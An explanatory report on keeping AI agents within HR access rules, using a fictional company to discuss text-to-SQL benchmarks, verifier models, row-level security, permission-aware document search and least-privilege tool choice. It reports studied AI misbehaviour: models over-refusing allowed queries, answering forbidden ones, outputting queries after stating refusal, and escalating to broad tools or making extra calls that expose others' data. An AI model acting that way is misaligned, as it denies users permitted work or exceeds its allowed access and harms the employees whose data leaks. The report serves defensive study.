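Row-level security keeps the other salaries from Piotr, but the model may misinterpret the query results. If he asks for the average warehouse salary, the database averages only the rows he may read. The only such row is his own, so the query returns his salary, 46,000, with no error or warning. The agent could report this as the warehouse average, and Piotr could put it in his budget. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) calls such results silent data subsets, meaning that the query succeeds but returns incomplete data that looks complete.

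*SilentProbe* (2026) tested models in a similar situation, using search services that return nothing, without an error, when a filter contains a term the service doesn't recognize. Asked how many people work in engineering roles at US companies, one model suggested several reasons for the empty result but still answered "0 people found". In another test, a model removed the filter and received 42,619,384 rows. Row-level security, which the study didn't involve, would have kept forbidden rows out of that result. The findings suggest that models often take missing rows to mean that no such records exist.

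PostgreSQL's row security setting can make a query fail with an error instead of silently removing rows the user isn't allowed to see. postgresqlco.nf's *row security* page recommends this where limited visibility could produce incorrect results. It is impractical for everyday use because it would also block an employee's request for their own salary. A simpler fix is for the agent's software to attach a note to each result, such as "covers only the user's own record".

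Such notes need careful wording because, as *Beyond Document Retrieval* points out, a refusal can disclose information. Everyone knows that Tarnbrook keeps salary records, so telling Piotr that he may not see them reveals nothing. But if he asks about Joan Birtles's absences and the agent replies that some have restricted medical reasons, he learns that she was ill.

### When a query counts as allowed

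Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, give the parser's check a formal definition. A role's policy, Π, is a set of triples of the form (table, column, operation), where the operation is reading, inserting, updating or deleting. Perm(*q*) is the set of triples that a query *q* needs. The rule is then:

*q* is allowed if Perm(*q*) ⊆ Π, and forbidden otherwise.

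Suppose Tarnbrook gave line managers no access to pay at all. Piotr's query needs five triples:

- (employees, name, read)
- (employees, department, read)
- (employees, employee_id, read)
- (compensation, salary, read)
- (compensation, employee_id, read)

His policy contains the first three triples but not the last two, so the query fails, as it would if only one were missing. The employee numbers count because the join uses them, even though they never appear in the answer.

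Fei and Yang apply this test to the expert's reference query to decide whether a question is allowed. They then apply it to the model's query. The model's query can fail even when the question is allowed, for example because the model joined a table it didn't need. The definition doesn't include rows, so it can't express a rule about a user's own row. It also doesn't cover indirect disclosure, such as working out a salary from permitted columns.

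### 21,502 cases

Fei and Yang took 53 databases, with 399 tables, from three benchmarks. Spider has relatively simple databases from many fields, BIRD has larger and messier ones, and LiveSQLBench imitates enterprise work and includes requests to change data. A language model invented plausible job roles for each database and gave each role permissions. Automatic checks rejected sets of roles that were too similar, too strict or too permissive. Each set then needed approval from at least three of four reviewers with database expertise. Of the 53 sets, 28 passed on the first attempt, 16 passed after the model tried again, and the reviewers corrected nine by hand. Fei and Yang also added "data operator" roles with broad, randomly chosen access.

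Pairing the questions with the roles produced 21,502 cases. In each test, the model received the question, the schema and the role's permissions, and had to write a query or refuse. Each result falls into one of six categories:

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Correct | The question was allowed, and the query obeyed the policy and gave the right result |
| Wrong | The question was allowed, and the query obeyed the policy but gave the wrong result |
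| Proper refusal | The question was forbidden, and the model refused |
| Violation correct | The question was forbidden or the query broke the policy, and the result was right |
| Violation wrong | The question was forbidden or the query broke the policy, and the result was wrong |
| Over-refusal | The question was allowed, but the model refused |

The violation rate is the share of all cases that fall into the two violation categories. It ranged widely between models:

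| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (coder) | 33.6% | 49.9% | 45.2% |
| Snowflake-R1-7b | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |
| *Forbidden cases in the dataset* | *47%* | *65%* | *76%* |

The last row helps to interpret the others. Snowflake-R1-7b, a small model specialized in text-to-SQL, has a violation rate that roughly matches the share of forbidden questions, which means it answers almost every question. GPT-5 refuses far more often, but its violation rates would be higher if they were calculated over forbidden questions alone. On LiveSQLBench, it may have answered almost a quarter of the forbidden questions.

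The violation rate also doesn't measure leakage, because Fei and Yang count a violation even when a model answers a forbidden question using only permitted columns. For GPT-5-mini on BIRD, such cases made up about 65% of violations. Piotr's agent would commit such a violation if it answered his question about pay with a useless but harmless list of warehouse staff.

A model with a low violation rate can be less useful because it also refuses allowed questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest violation rate on LiveSQLBench, but it refused an allowed question in 8.6% of all cases, compared with 4.5% for GPT-5. GPT-5 gave a correct and compliant answer to only 28.7% of the allowed questions on that benchmark.

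Violations became more common as the reference query contained more joins. Fei and Yang attribute this to the difficulty of following permissions across tables. Part of the increase may also occur because a query with more joins usually needs more columns, so a role is more likely to lack access to one of them. Violations also rose with BIRD's difficulty ratings. GPT-5's violation rate was 9.4% on simple questions and 13.3% on the hardest. The rate for Llama3-SQLCoder-8b, which almost never refuses, rose from 61.2% to 81.2%, which suggests that the share of forbidden questions grew by about a third. Relative to that share, GPT-5 did only slightly worse on the hardest questions than on simple ones.

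Tarnbrook's rules control access by row, which the main benchmark doesn't cover. Fei and Yang tested row rules in a small pilot of 298 cases from five Spider databases. GPT-5's violation rate was 2.2%, but its over-refusal rate was 9.2%, compared with 2.0% on the main Spider test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar results. The pilot is too small to settle the matter, but if its results hold for HR data, a good model with row rules in its prompt would withhold Joan's own records from her more often than it would show her someone else's.

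The benchmark appeared in July 2026, but the newest models it covers are GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, so it has no results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Newer models may well do better, just as GPT-5 did better than the older GPT-4o-mini, which had a violation rate of 29.7% on BIRD.

### Hiding columns, training and reasoning

An employer might try to prevent violations by leaving forbidden columns out of the schema the model is given. Fei and Yang tested this on the BIRD benchmark. It helped the weaker models somewhat, reducing Snowflake-R1-7b's violation rate from 65.1% to 55.3%, but GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 26.8%.

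A model given the full schema can identify that a question needs a forbidden column and refuse. If the column is hidden, the model has less evidence that the question is forbidden, so it tries to answer another way. Suppose Tarnbrook removes `reason` from the description of `absence` that Piotr's agent receives. When he asks why Joan was away, the model might give the dates instead, or guess the column name `reason` and query it. GPT-5-mini did both more often when forbidden columns were hidden. Its queries used real but forbidden columns 144 times per round, compared with 69 when it had the full schema. Hiding columns can still reduce what the model reveals about the database, but the database must reject queries that use forbidden columns.

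Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) made models refuse more often without making them much better at telling which questions to refuse. Fei and Yang trained Llama3-SQLCoder-8b on Spider questions with roles attached. On new Spider questions, the model's violation rate fell from 50.4% to 5.6%, but it refused about two in five of the questions it should have answered. On BIRD, which it hadn't been trained on, the share of allowed questions that it answered correctly and within the rules fell from 38.2% to 17.0%. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt was no more reliable, and made one DeepSeek model worse.

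Fei and Yang report that Snowflake-R1-7b's written reasoning often concludes correctly that it should refuse, but the model still outputs a query. They give no figure for how often this happens. In the example they print, a user asks to mark overdue audits in a table that the user's role isn't allowed to change. The model's reasoning notes that this requires an update, but its final query only reads the audit records. Fei and Yang suggest that training may have rewarded completing tasks more than following rules. Employers shouldn't treat a model's reasoning as evidence that it obeyed a rule, since only the final query reaches the database.

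### A second model as verifier

If a model doesn't reliably follow an access policy when it writes queries, another model could check them. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) compared three designs on role-restricted versions of Spider and BIRD, with about 55,000 cases. In the one-step design, a model received the question and the access policy, and either wrote a query or refused. In the two-step design, one model wrote the query without seeing the policy, and a second model checked the query against it. In the third, a fine-tuned model did both jobs.

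They scored refusals by F1, which combines precision (how many refusals were justified) with recall (how many forbidden requests the system refused). A perfect score is 1. These results are for prompts without worked examples:

| Model | Spider, one step | Spider, two steps | BIRD, one step | BIRD, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
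| LLaMA 3.1 (8B) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

The verifier improved every score, and the weakest model gained most. In one example, a user was allowed to see the names of employees and departments but not salaries. When the user asked for average salaries, the one-step model wrote the query, while the verifier detected the forbidden column and refused. A fine-tuned Mistral model scored even higher on Spider, the dataset it was trained on, reaching 0.93, but it scored only 0.66 on BIRD. As in Fei and Yang's training experiment, the skill didn't transfer well to unfamiliar databases.

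Klisura and colleagues also found that smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" followed by a query. If the agent's software extracts and runs any SQL in the output, it would run that query despite the refusal.

All three designs performed worse with long policies. On BIRD, the two-step design's F1 fell from 0.90 with policies of about 2,700 characters to 0.69 with policies of about 22,700. Klisura and colleagues report that leakage, the share of queries wrongly permitted, rose from 5.5% to 33.0%. That increase is doubtful because they also report a recall of 97.4% for the long policies, which would mean that the verifier let through fewer than 3% of forbidden requests. The two figures are incompatible, so it isn't clear whether long policies made the system leak more or refuse too much.

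A verifier can also miss the same violations as the first model. Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*, tested the two-step design with the same model for both steps. They used subtler rules, which might allow `salary` inside an average but not on its own. The small model Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B broke the rules on 30.7% of their Spider questions without a verifier and still did so on 13.0% with one. Adding the verifier also reduced the share of questions that received a safe, working query from 50.1% to 28.1%.

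For rules about tables and columns, an employer could use a deterministic program as the verifier instead of a language model. Klisura and colleagues labelled their own cases with a program that compares the columns a query needs with the user's permissions. Fei and Yang did the same with SQLGlot, an open-source parser. Such a program is faster than a language model, and a long policy doesn't make it less accurate.

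### Letting the database decide

The strongest argument for enforcing access rules in the database is that they hold even when the model writes the wrong query. *GROUND* (2026) compared several systems on 100 synthetic business questions. Without an enforced policy on which rows a user may see, a model broke the row rules on 78% of questions. Giving it exact definitions of the business terms cut this to 35%, and enforcing the policy cut it to zero. The test was small and artificial, but the result makes sense, since a precise definition of "salary" doesn't specify whose salary a user may see.

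Fei and Yang agree that the database should enforce the rules, but they argue that blocking a query prevents the leak and still leaves the user without an answer or a correct refusal. In their example, a sales analyst asks which departments have the highest average sales per employee. The model joins sales figures to employee records that the analyst isn't allowed to read, and the database rejects the query. The analyst can't tell whether the question is forbidden or whether a different query would have worked.

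This is a good reason to improve the model, but not to let it make the final decision, because wrongly blocking a query does less harm than leaking a salary.

Software can also send a rejection back to the model so that it can correct the query. Miyamoto and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5. With the rules only in its prompt, the model broke them on 20.4% of the Spider questions and 17.8% of the BIRD questions. When a deterministic checker reported the violation and the model could try again up to three times, the rates fell to 0.5% and 5.0%. On Spider, the share of questions that received a safe, working query rose from 58.2% to 68.4%. The checker could detect the remaining violations, so a live system could block them.

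PCC-SQL prevents a language model from breaking column access rules while it writes a query. A language model gives every possible next token a score and chooses among the highest-scoring ones. PCC-SQL tracks the position in the query and sets the score of each forbidden column to minus infinity, so the model can't choose it. For example, the model can't choose the column `salary` right after `SELECT`, but it can after `SELECT AVG(`, so it can write a query for the average instead. In tests on three small open models, PCC-SQL never broke a column rule, and one model gave a safe, working query for 88.7% of the Spider benchmark questions.

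The method needs access to the model's internal scores, which companies such as Anthropic don't provide for their commercial models. It covers only basic SQL and considers one query at a time. A safe query may also answer the wrong question. On the allowed Spider questions, the largest model's results matched the reference only 48.2% of the time. Permitted averages need their own controls, because the average salary of a department with one employee is that employee's salary.

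At Tarnbrook, row-level security or a restricted view should decide which salaries Piotr's query can return, and the model should have enough information about the rules to explain the result. It could then tell him that he can see only his own pay and suggest asking Greta for the warehouse total. If the model gets this wrong, Piotr receives a confusing answer but still can't see his colleagues' salaries.

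## Document search over personnel files

Row-level security protects Tarnbrook's `compensation` table, but not a spreadsheet copied from it. Greta Lund exports salaries for the annual pay review, and Piotr Wrona writes review letters that repeat the ratings in `reviews`. Both save them on a shared drive, where each folder has an access list of who may open its files. An agent that searches the drive won't necessarily follow those lists, because it usually searches a separate copy of the text.

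### How the access list gets lost

Document search compares passages by their vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The software computes the vectors in advance and stores them with the text in an index. When Joan Birtles asks a question, the software returns a small number of passages, such as the 10 whose vectors are closest to that of her question.

The shared drive checks a file's access list whenever somebody opens the file, but searching the index bypasses that check because the index is outside the drive. Suppose Tarnbrook's indexing program logs in with a service account that can read everything, and copies only the text. The index then has no record of who may read each file, so Joan's question can bring up a grievance file she isn't allowed to open. To prevent this, the program has to copy the access lists too and keep them current.

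*Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) describes many vector databases, the products that store such indexes, as having no access control of their own, so developers add a filter in application code. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that early releases of several did not require a login. It also cites research showing that most of a passage's text can be reconstructed from its vector, so Tarnbrook has to guard the vectors as carefully as the files.

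### The salary spreadsheet nobody had found

In March 2024 Greta accidentally saved `pay_review_2024.xlsx`, which lists everyone's salary, in a folder called "Site move" instead of the payroll folder. All staff can open "Site move" because it once held the floor plans for a new warehouse, but nobody looked there for more than two years.

Then Joan asks the agent, "How does my pay compare with other people's in the warehouse?" The agent queries the database, which returns only her own salary. It also searches the documents. The spreadsheet doesn't contain the words "compare" or "other people", but its rows are close in meaning to her question, so they come near the top of the results. The search software checks the access list, finds that Joan may open the file, and passes the rows to the model, which includes her colleagues' salaries in its answer.

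Delegated access, row-level security and the permission check all worked. Greta made the only mistake, and it had been harmless when people could find the file only by luck.

Microsoft calls this problem oversharing and describes it as one of the most common risks when organizations deploy Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for searching and summarizing a company's emails, files and chats. Copilot shows users only data that they have permission to view. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* gives an example much like Greta's, in which a site with sensitive HR documents is open to "Everyone except external users", a group that includes the whole workforce. When employees had to navigate to the site themselves, they might never have noticed that they had access. Microsoft's explanation is sound here, even though the company has an interest in blaming its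 customers' settings, because an assistant that ignored the access lists would be worse.

The fix is to find the folder and correct its access list. Microsoft names sharing with that all-staff group as a common cause, so a report of everything open to the group is a good place to start. Correcting the lists will disrupt some people who have come to rely on access they were never meant to have. Microsoft also lets administrators hide a whole site from Copilot, but anyone who browses to a file there can still open it.

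Tarnbrook could avoid much of this work by indexing less. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises organizations to tightly control which content a document-search tool indexes. If the agent searched only the staff handbook and the policy folder, the spreadsheet would still be in the wrong place, but the agent wouldn't find it when answering Joan's question.

### Filtering after the search

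Suppose the index holds 9,000 passages and Joan is allowed to read 2,700 of them, or 30%. She asks, "Can I come back part-time after an operation?" Of the ten closest passages, she is allowed to read only the three from the handbook; four others are from colleagues' sickness letters and three are from payroll notes about individuals.

If the software searches first and filters afterwards, it discards seven of the ten passages it fetched and gives the model the other three. The clause Joan needs, on phased returns to work, ranks 14th overall, so the search doesn't fetch it. The agent may then tell her that Tarnbrook has no such policy.

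If the software filters first, it searches only the 2,700 permitted passages and returns the ten closest. The clause on phased returns now ranks fourth, so the model can answer the question. If the filter works, neither method gives the model a forbidden passage, but filtering first gives Joan more useful text.

*CHSR-RRF* (2026) measured a similar effect in a search system for school materials, which filtered by curriculum instead of permissions. Without a filter, 76% of the results were outside the curriculum. Filtering after the search reduced every retrieval score to zero. Filtering before the search raised one standard score, which measures whether relevant passages rank near the top, to 0.55 out of 1. But about 17% of the results were still outside the curriculum, and a similar error rate would be unacceptable for personnel files.

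Filtering afterwards can work well if the software fetches enough passages to begin with. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, calculate how far to widen the search with an inflation factor:

λ = ⌈passages in the index ÷ passages in the index that the user may read⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. For Joan, 9,000 ÷ 2,700 is 3.33, so λ is 4, and the software should fetch 40 passages to find ten she may read. Those 40 would include the clause ranked 14th. For an agency worker who may read only 90 passages, λ is 100, and the software would have to fetch 1,000.

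The formula works best when forbidden passages are spread evenly across subjects, but in personnel files they are concentrated in some subjects. For example, a search about sick pay returns sickness letters that Joan isn't allowed to read, so fewer than ten of the closest 40 passages might be ones she can read.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested search over an agent's stored memories, some of which the current user wasn't allowed to see. Filtering the 20 closest memories after the search found exactly as much permitted evidence as filtering before ranking. The search was wide enough for this because each test had only eight distracting items, too few to fill the list. With no filter, forbidden memories reached the model's input in 82% of cases.

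A short list of results can also reveal that restricted passages exist. If Joan searches for "disciplinary hearing Hamid Sael" and sees two results where the interface normally shows ten, she can guess that eight were withheld. Filtering by permission before selecting the top ten avoids this, because the search then fills the list with the next passages she is allowed to see.

### Where the filter runs

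Whether the filter runs in the database or in application code affects the risk of a leak. *Beyond Similarity Search* simulated the kinds of bug that occur in application filters and found leaks in 0.2% of 1,000 queries, compared with none when PostgreSQL did the filtering. The 0.2% depends on which bugs the simulation included, so it isn't an estimate for real companies. At that rate, Tarnbrook would have four leaks a day if its 400 employees each asked five questions a day.

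*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting document search, likewise concludes that late access checks are much riskier than early ones, and that enforcing access checks inside the database eliminated leaks between customers who shared a system. But a database that enforces these checks doesn't always apply them before it searches. PostgreSQL can store vectors as well as ordinary tables, but in the tests described below, its row-level security removed forbidden passages after the vector search had chosen its candidates. The model never received the forbidden passages, but the search had to be widened to find enough permitted ones.

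### Separate indexes for each role

A company with millions of passages can't compare every one with every question, so it uses an approximate index, usually a graph that links each passage to similar ones. The search starts at one passage and repeatedly follows links to passages closer to the question. This makes filtering before the search difficult, because removing the forbidden passages also removes their links, and the search may no longer be able to reach some of the permitted ones. One type of index, ACORN, gives each passage extra links to keep the permitted ones connected.

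Another solution is to keep a separate index for each role, containing only what that role may read. Searches are fast and need little or no filtering, but the company has to store a passage once for each role that may read it.

*HONEYBEE* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off with synthetic permissions for 1,000 users and 100 roles. An index for each role took 3.5 to 7 times as much memory as one shared index. When users held several roles, an index for each combination of roles took 75 to 408 times as much and was only slightly faster.

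The HoneyBee search system groups roles whose documents overlap and gives each group an index. It starts with one index for everyone and keeps splitting the largest, choosing the split that saves the most search time for each unit of extra memory. A final filter removes anything the user may not read. In a test modelled on a company hierarchy, where the average user could read 3.6% of the documents, HoneyBee returned ten results up to six times faster than row-level security on a shared index, with 1.4 times the memory. For 100 results it was about 13.5 times faster, because row-level security then had to examine more than 3,000 candidates for each question.

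HoneyBee's advantage depends heavily on the permissions. When the average user could read 28.5% of the documents, row-level security on a shared index was about as fast as separate role indexes. When the researchers assigned permissions at random, HoneyBee was only 1.3 times faster and used 1.9 times the memory, because the roles had too little in common to group well.

Han and colleagues' system, VEDA, was 8.7 to 42.6 times faster than HoneyBee in their tests. HoneyBee keeps everything a role may read in one index, whereas VEDA sorts passages into blocks according to exactly which roles may read them, then copies or merges blocks within a storage limit. It first searches the indexes that contain only permitted passages, and widens its search of a mixed index only if that might find a closer match. A separate index for each role would have needed 5.3 to 15.1 times the storage of a single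 index.

| Design | Search speed | Storage | When permissions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared index, filter afterwards | Slow for users who may read little | 1× | Immediate, if the filter uses current permissions |
| HoneyBee, ten results | Up to 6 times faster than a shared index | 1.4× | Software updates the affected indexes |
| Index for each role | Fast | 3.5–15.1× | Software adds or removes passages in that role's index |
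| Index for each combination of roles | Slightly faster again | Up to 408× | Software may have to update many copies |

Tarnbrook has too few vectors to need these systems. If each vector has 384 numbers of four bytes each, all 9,000 take up about 14 megabytes. Han and colleagues found that below roughly 3,000 vectors, comparing the question with every vector was faster than using a graph. Joan is allowed to read 2,700 of the 9,000 passages, so the software can select their vectors and compare her question with each one. This is the simplest form of filtering first, and it can't miss a permitted passage whose vector is close to the question's.

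Role indexes would also be a poor fit for Tarnbrook's rules. An index for the "line manager" role would contain the review letters of every manager's reports, so Tarnbrook would still need to filter results by who is asking.

### When permissions change

Greta finds the spreadsheet and closes the "Site move" folder to other staff at ten o'clock. From then on, Joan can't open the folder on the shared drive. The search index keeps using the old access list until the software updates it.

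The delay is short in small test systems. *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems* (2026) measured a search service that checked for changes every two seconds. New documents took 0.9 seconds on average to enter the index, and 2 seconds at most. That test covered changes to content, and a company may update permissions on a different schedule. Large products can be much slower. EPC Group, a consultancy, reports that hiding a SharePoint site with more than 500,000 items from Copilot can take over a week.

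The way an index stores permissions affects the delay. If every passage has its own copy of the access list, closing a folder of 300 files with 20 passages each means updating 6,000 entries. If each passage stores only a file number and the filter looks up the access list in a separate table, far fewer entries change. If each role has its own index, the software has to remove the passages themselves. Han and colleagues warn that removing many passages from one large graph can break it apart and force a complete rebuild, while smaller indexes confine the repair to the affected part.

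Checking permissions again before the retrieved text reaches the model closes most of the gap. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defences, describes designs that do this. Tarnbrook could filter first using the index's copy of the access lists, then check on the shared drive whether Joan may still open the files behind the ten chosen passages. This adds at most ten quick lookups to each question. The agent might take a while to find a file that someone has just shared with Joan, but that delay doesn't expose anything to her that she isn't allowed to see.

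### Files that mix public and confidential passages

Tarnbrook's warehouse handbook has 30 pages on shifts, safety and leave. Its last page lists the employees who may not drive a forklift, with the medical reason for each. The drive has one access list for the whole file. If Joan has access, the agent can tell her when her shift starts, but it can also tell her about a colleague's epilepsy. Removing her access would block both answers.

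Splitting the file into passages lets each one carry its own label, such as "all staff" or "payroll only", which the filter can check instead of the file's access list. The agent could then search the first 30 pages on Joan's behalf and leave out the last page. She could still open the file herself and read the list on that page, so Tarnbrook would also have to restrict the original file or move the page to a separate one. For a document revised once a year, moving the page is simpler than labelling passages.

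Labels also depend on where the software splits the text. A passage might begin with the last safety rule and end with the first two names on the medical list. The stricter label would hide a safety rule from Joan, and the looser one would reveal two diagnoses. The software should split at headings where possible and otherwise apply the stricter label.

The labels also have to be correct, whether a person or a program assigns them. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that one family of search defences became vulnerable when researchers corrupted 5% to 10% of the labels at random. At Tarnbrook, 5% would be 450 passages. In one study covered by the survey, the recall of a filter that infers confidentiality from the wording fell to about 74% when users left out the name of the project they were asking about. Such a filter may be suitable for finding mislabelled files, but it shouldn't be the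 only control on who reads a medical note.

*SD-RAG* (2026) proposes redacting confidential details within a passage. The system retrieves the passage and the privacy rules that apply to it, redacts the text, and gives only the redacted version to the model that writes the answer. For Joan, the forklift page might become "Some employees may not drive a forklift. Ask your manager if you are unsure." The answering model never receives the redacted names, so a user can't persuade it to reveal them. However, the redaction step still has to recognize everything that identifies someone, and in a team of five, "the night supervisor" may be enough.

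### Bad permissions and broken ones

Joan found the spreadsheet because a product followed a bad permission. Early in 2026, Copilot had a different fault, this time in how it handled protected emails. Companies can label an email "confidential" and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, which restricts what software may do with labelled content. Microsoft acknowledged in a service alert, quoted by Windows Central, that Copilot Chat was summarizing labelled emails even where such a policy was in place.

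Microsoft first identified the bug on 21 January, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. It affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders but not the inbox, though sent emails often include the messages they reply to. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" and began releasing a fix in early February, as HotHardware's *Microsoft Blames Bug For Copilot Exposing Confidential Emails In Summaries* reports.

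Microsoft conceded that Copilot should have excluded the protected content, but maintained that its access controls "remained intact", in a statement quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*. The bug affected sent mail and drafts, which people can normally read in their own mailboxes, and this supports Microsoft's account. Some coverage made it sound as if Copilot had shown people one another's email. For example, the AI-written summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) refers to "privacy breaches".

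The failure still matters for personnel data. Suppose Greta emails Tarnbrook's lawyer about a dismissal and labels the message confidential so that Copilot won't process it. The label is meant to keep the email's contents out of the model's input and out of any summary she might later paste into a shared document. With the bug, Copilot processed the email despite the label, although it still applied the permissions that let her read it.

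| Case | Was the employer's rule right? | Did the product follow it? | Who can fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary spreadsheet in an open folder | No | Yes | The employer |
| Application filter with a bug | Yes | No | Whoever maintains the filter |
| Copilot and labelled emails | Yes | Access rule yes, label rule no | Microsoft |

Reviewing access lists would reveal the spreadsheet but neither bug, because both bugs occurred even though the lists and labels were correct. Tarnbrook has to test the product to find faults in it. Greta could write a harmless email containing an invented word, label it confidential, and ask the agent about that word after each update. She needs to put a copy in every folder, because a test that covered only the inbox would have missed the Copilot bug.

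## Limiting access to what the task needs

On 4 December Greta Lund tells the agent: "Joan Birtles's November bonus is down as 50. It should be 500. Please correct it." To do this, the agent needs only one value in one row of the `compensation` table. As payroll officer, Greta is allowed to read 400 salaries, 400 bonuses and the reason for every absence, and delegated access lets the agent read them too.

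A role has to cover everything its holder might do in a month, so it always allows more access than a single task needs. Suppose an agent is asked to correct a typing error in one employee's bonus and reads all 400 bonuses to see whether anyone else has the same error. The login is valid and row-level security allows the query, but the model's input now includes 399 bonuses that the task didn't require.

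### Choosing a broader tool than necessary

How often agents overreach in this way depends heavily on the model. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools that can each complete it alone. Three of the tools have narrow permissions and three have broad ones. For example, to answer a question about a calendar, one tool might read only the calendar while another opens the whole workspace, including email and files. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that the narrow tools were sufficient, so an agent that picks a broad one is using more access than the task needs.

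The agent gets up to five turns. During the test, narrow tools fail for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a connection error. The over-privilege rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses any broad tool while it still has a narrow one left to try. The table also gives the rate for the 99 scenarios in which the broad tool's fault was to expose more data than the task needed. (Most of the overall rates are weighted averages of the study's figures for five types of risk.)

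| Model | All scenarios | Excess data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 54.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 49.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 44.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 10.1% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 14.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 1.0% |

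Six of the eleven models exceed 30%. Even models that usually start with narrow tools choose broad ones more often when tools fail. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, but did so in another 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 more after trying two.

The study defines a violation strictly. Trying the administrator's tool after two connection errors counts as one because a third narrow tool remained, though many people would do the same. But a connection error isn't evidence that the agent needs more access. At Tarnbrook, an agent that behaved this way would read more personal data on days when the HR system was unreliable. The scenarios also guarantee that a narrow tool is enough, which real work doesn't, so the rates measure a preference, not how often agents would overreach in an office.

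Ordinary safety training doesn't remove the preference. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut one small Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's over-privilege rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. These results are compatible, since a calendar question isn't harmful and the model has no reason to refuse it.

Instructions help a little. Yang and colleagues told models to prefer the least privileged tool, avoid elevated permissions, and retry at the same level before moving up. This lowered the rate, but had less effect once tools began to fail. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reports that with a similar prompt, a small Qwen model's rate fell from 45.2% to 41.2% on the same 544 scenarios.

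Training aimed directly at the problem works better. Yang and colleagues first showed models worked examples of choosing a narrow tool and then rewarded them for finishing tasks without escalating early. The share of scenarios in which Qwen3-8B overreached fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no change in its scores for general knowledge and mathematics. That is a large improvement, but the model still overreaches in more than a quarter of the scenarios.

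The skill also transfers poorly. Tu and Tu trained their model on 1,500 of their own tasks, and the share of held-out tasks from the same environment that it completed safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. The trained model scored 45.0% on Yang and colleagues' scenarios, which is no improvement. After training on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on those scenarios, it reached 38.1%, or 26.7% with the prompt added. An employer buying an agent "trained for least privilege" would want to know what tasks it was trained on.

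### Reading more than the request asks for

An agent can also choose suitable tools but use too many of them. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 720 requests in eight fields, including HR systems, with six tools in each field. For every request, annotators marked the smallest set of tools needed to answer its literal wording. For example, "check my balance" needs one call for the balance and no transaction history.

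They report two ratios:

- scope inflation = tools called ÷ tools needed
- completion = needed tools called ÷ tools needed

A perfect agent scores 1 on both measures. All seven models tested had an average scope inflation above 1, from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3 also had the lowest completion, so its low scope inflation reflects leaving out calls it needed rather than restraint.

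The wording of the request mattered most. Zhang and colleagues wrote a precise, a moderate and a vague version of each request, all requiring the same minimal set of tools. Models called almost no unnecessary tools when the request was precise, but 2.7 times as many tools as necessary when it was vague. "Correct Joan's November bonus to 500" should therefore be much safer than "Sort out Joan's pay", even if Greta means the same thing by both.

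People who judged 340 of the extra calls considered 71% unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% wanted. For precise requests, the unwanted share was 93%. They were considering the user's wishes, but in HR the extra data often belongs to somebody else. Even if Greta approves of a call that fetches Hamid Sael's salary, the call may still be improper.

Zhang and colleagues explain the behaviour with a simple model of costs. Let *c*₁ be the cost of leaving out a tool that turns out to be necessary, and *c*₂ the cost of an unnecessary call. An agent that minimizes its expected cost calls a tool whenever the probability that it is needed exceeds

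τ = *c*₂ ÷ (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

If leaving something out is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary call, τ is 0.1. An agent that estimates a 15% chance that other people's bonuses are relevant to Greta's request will then read them. The account fits the finding on vague requests, since vagueness makes more tools look possibly relevant, and the finding that a model's randomness setting made no difference. Zhang and colleagues present it only as an interpretation, and these findings don't prove that models make any such calculation.

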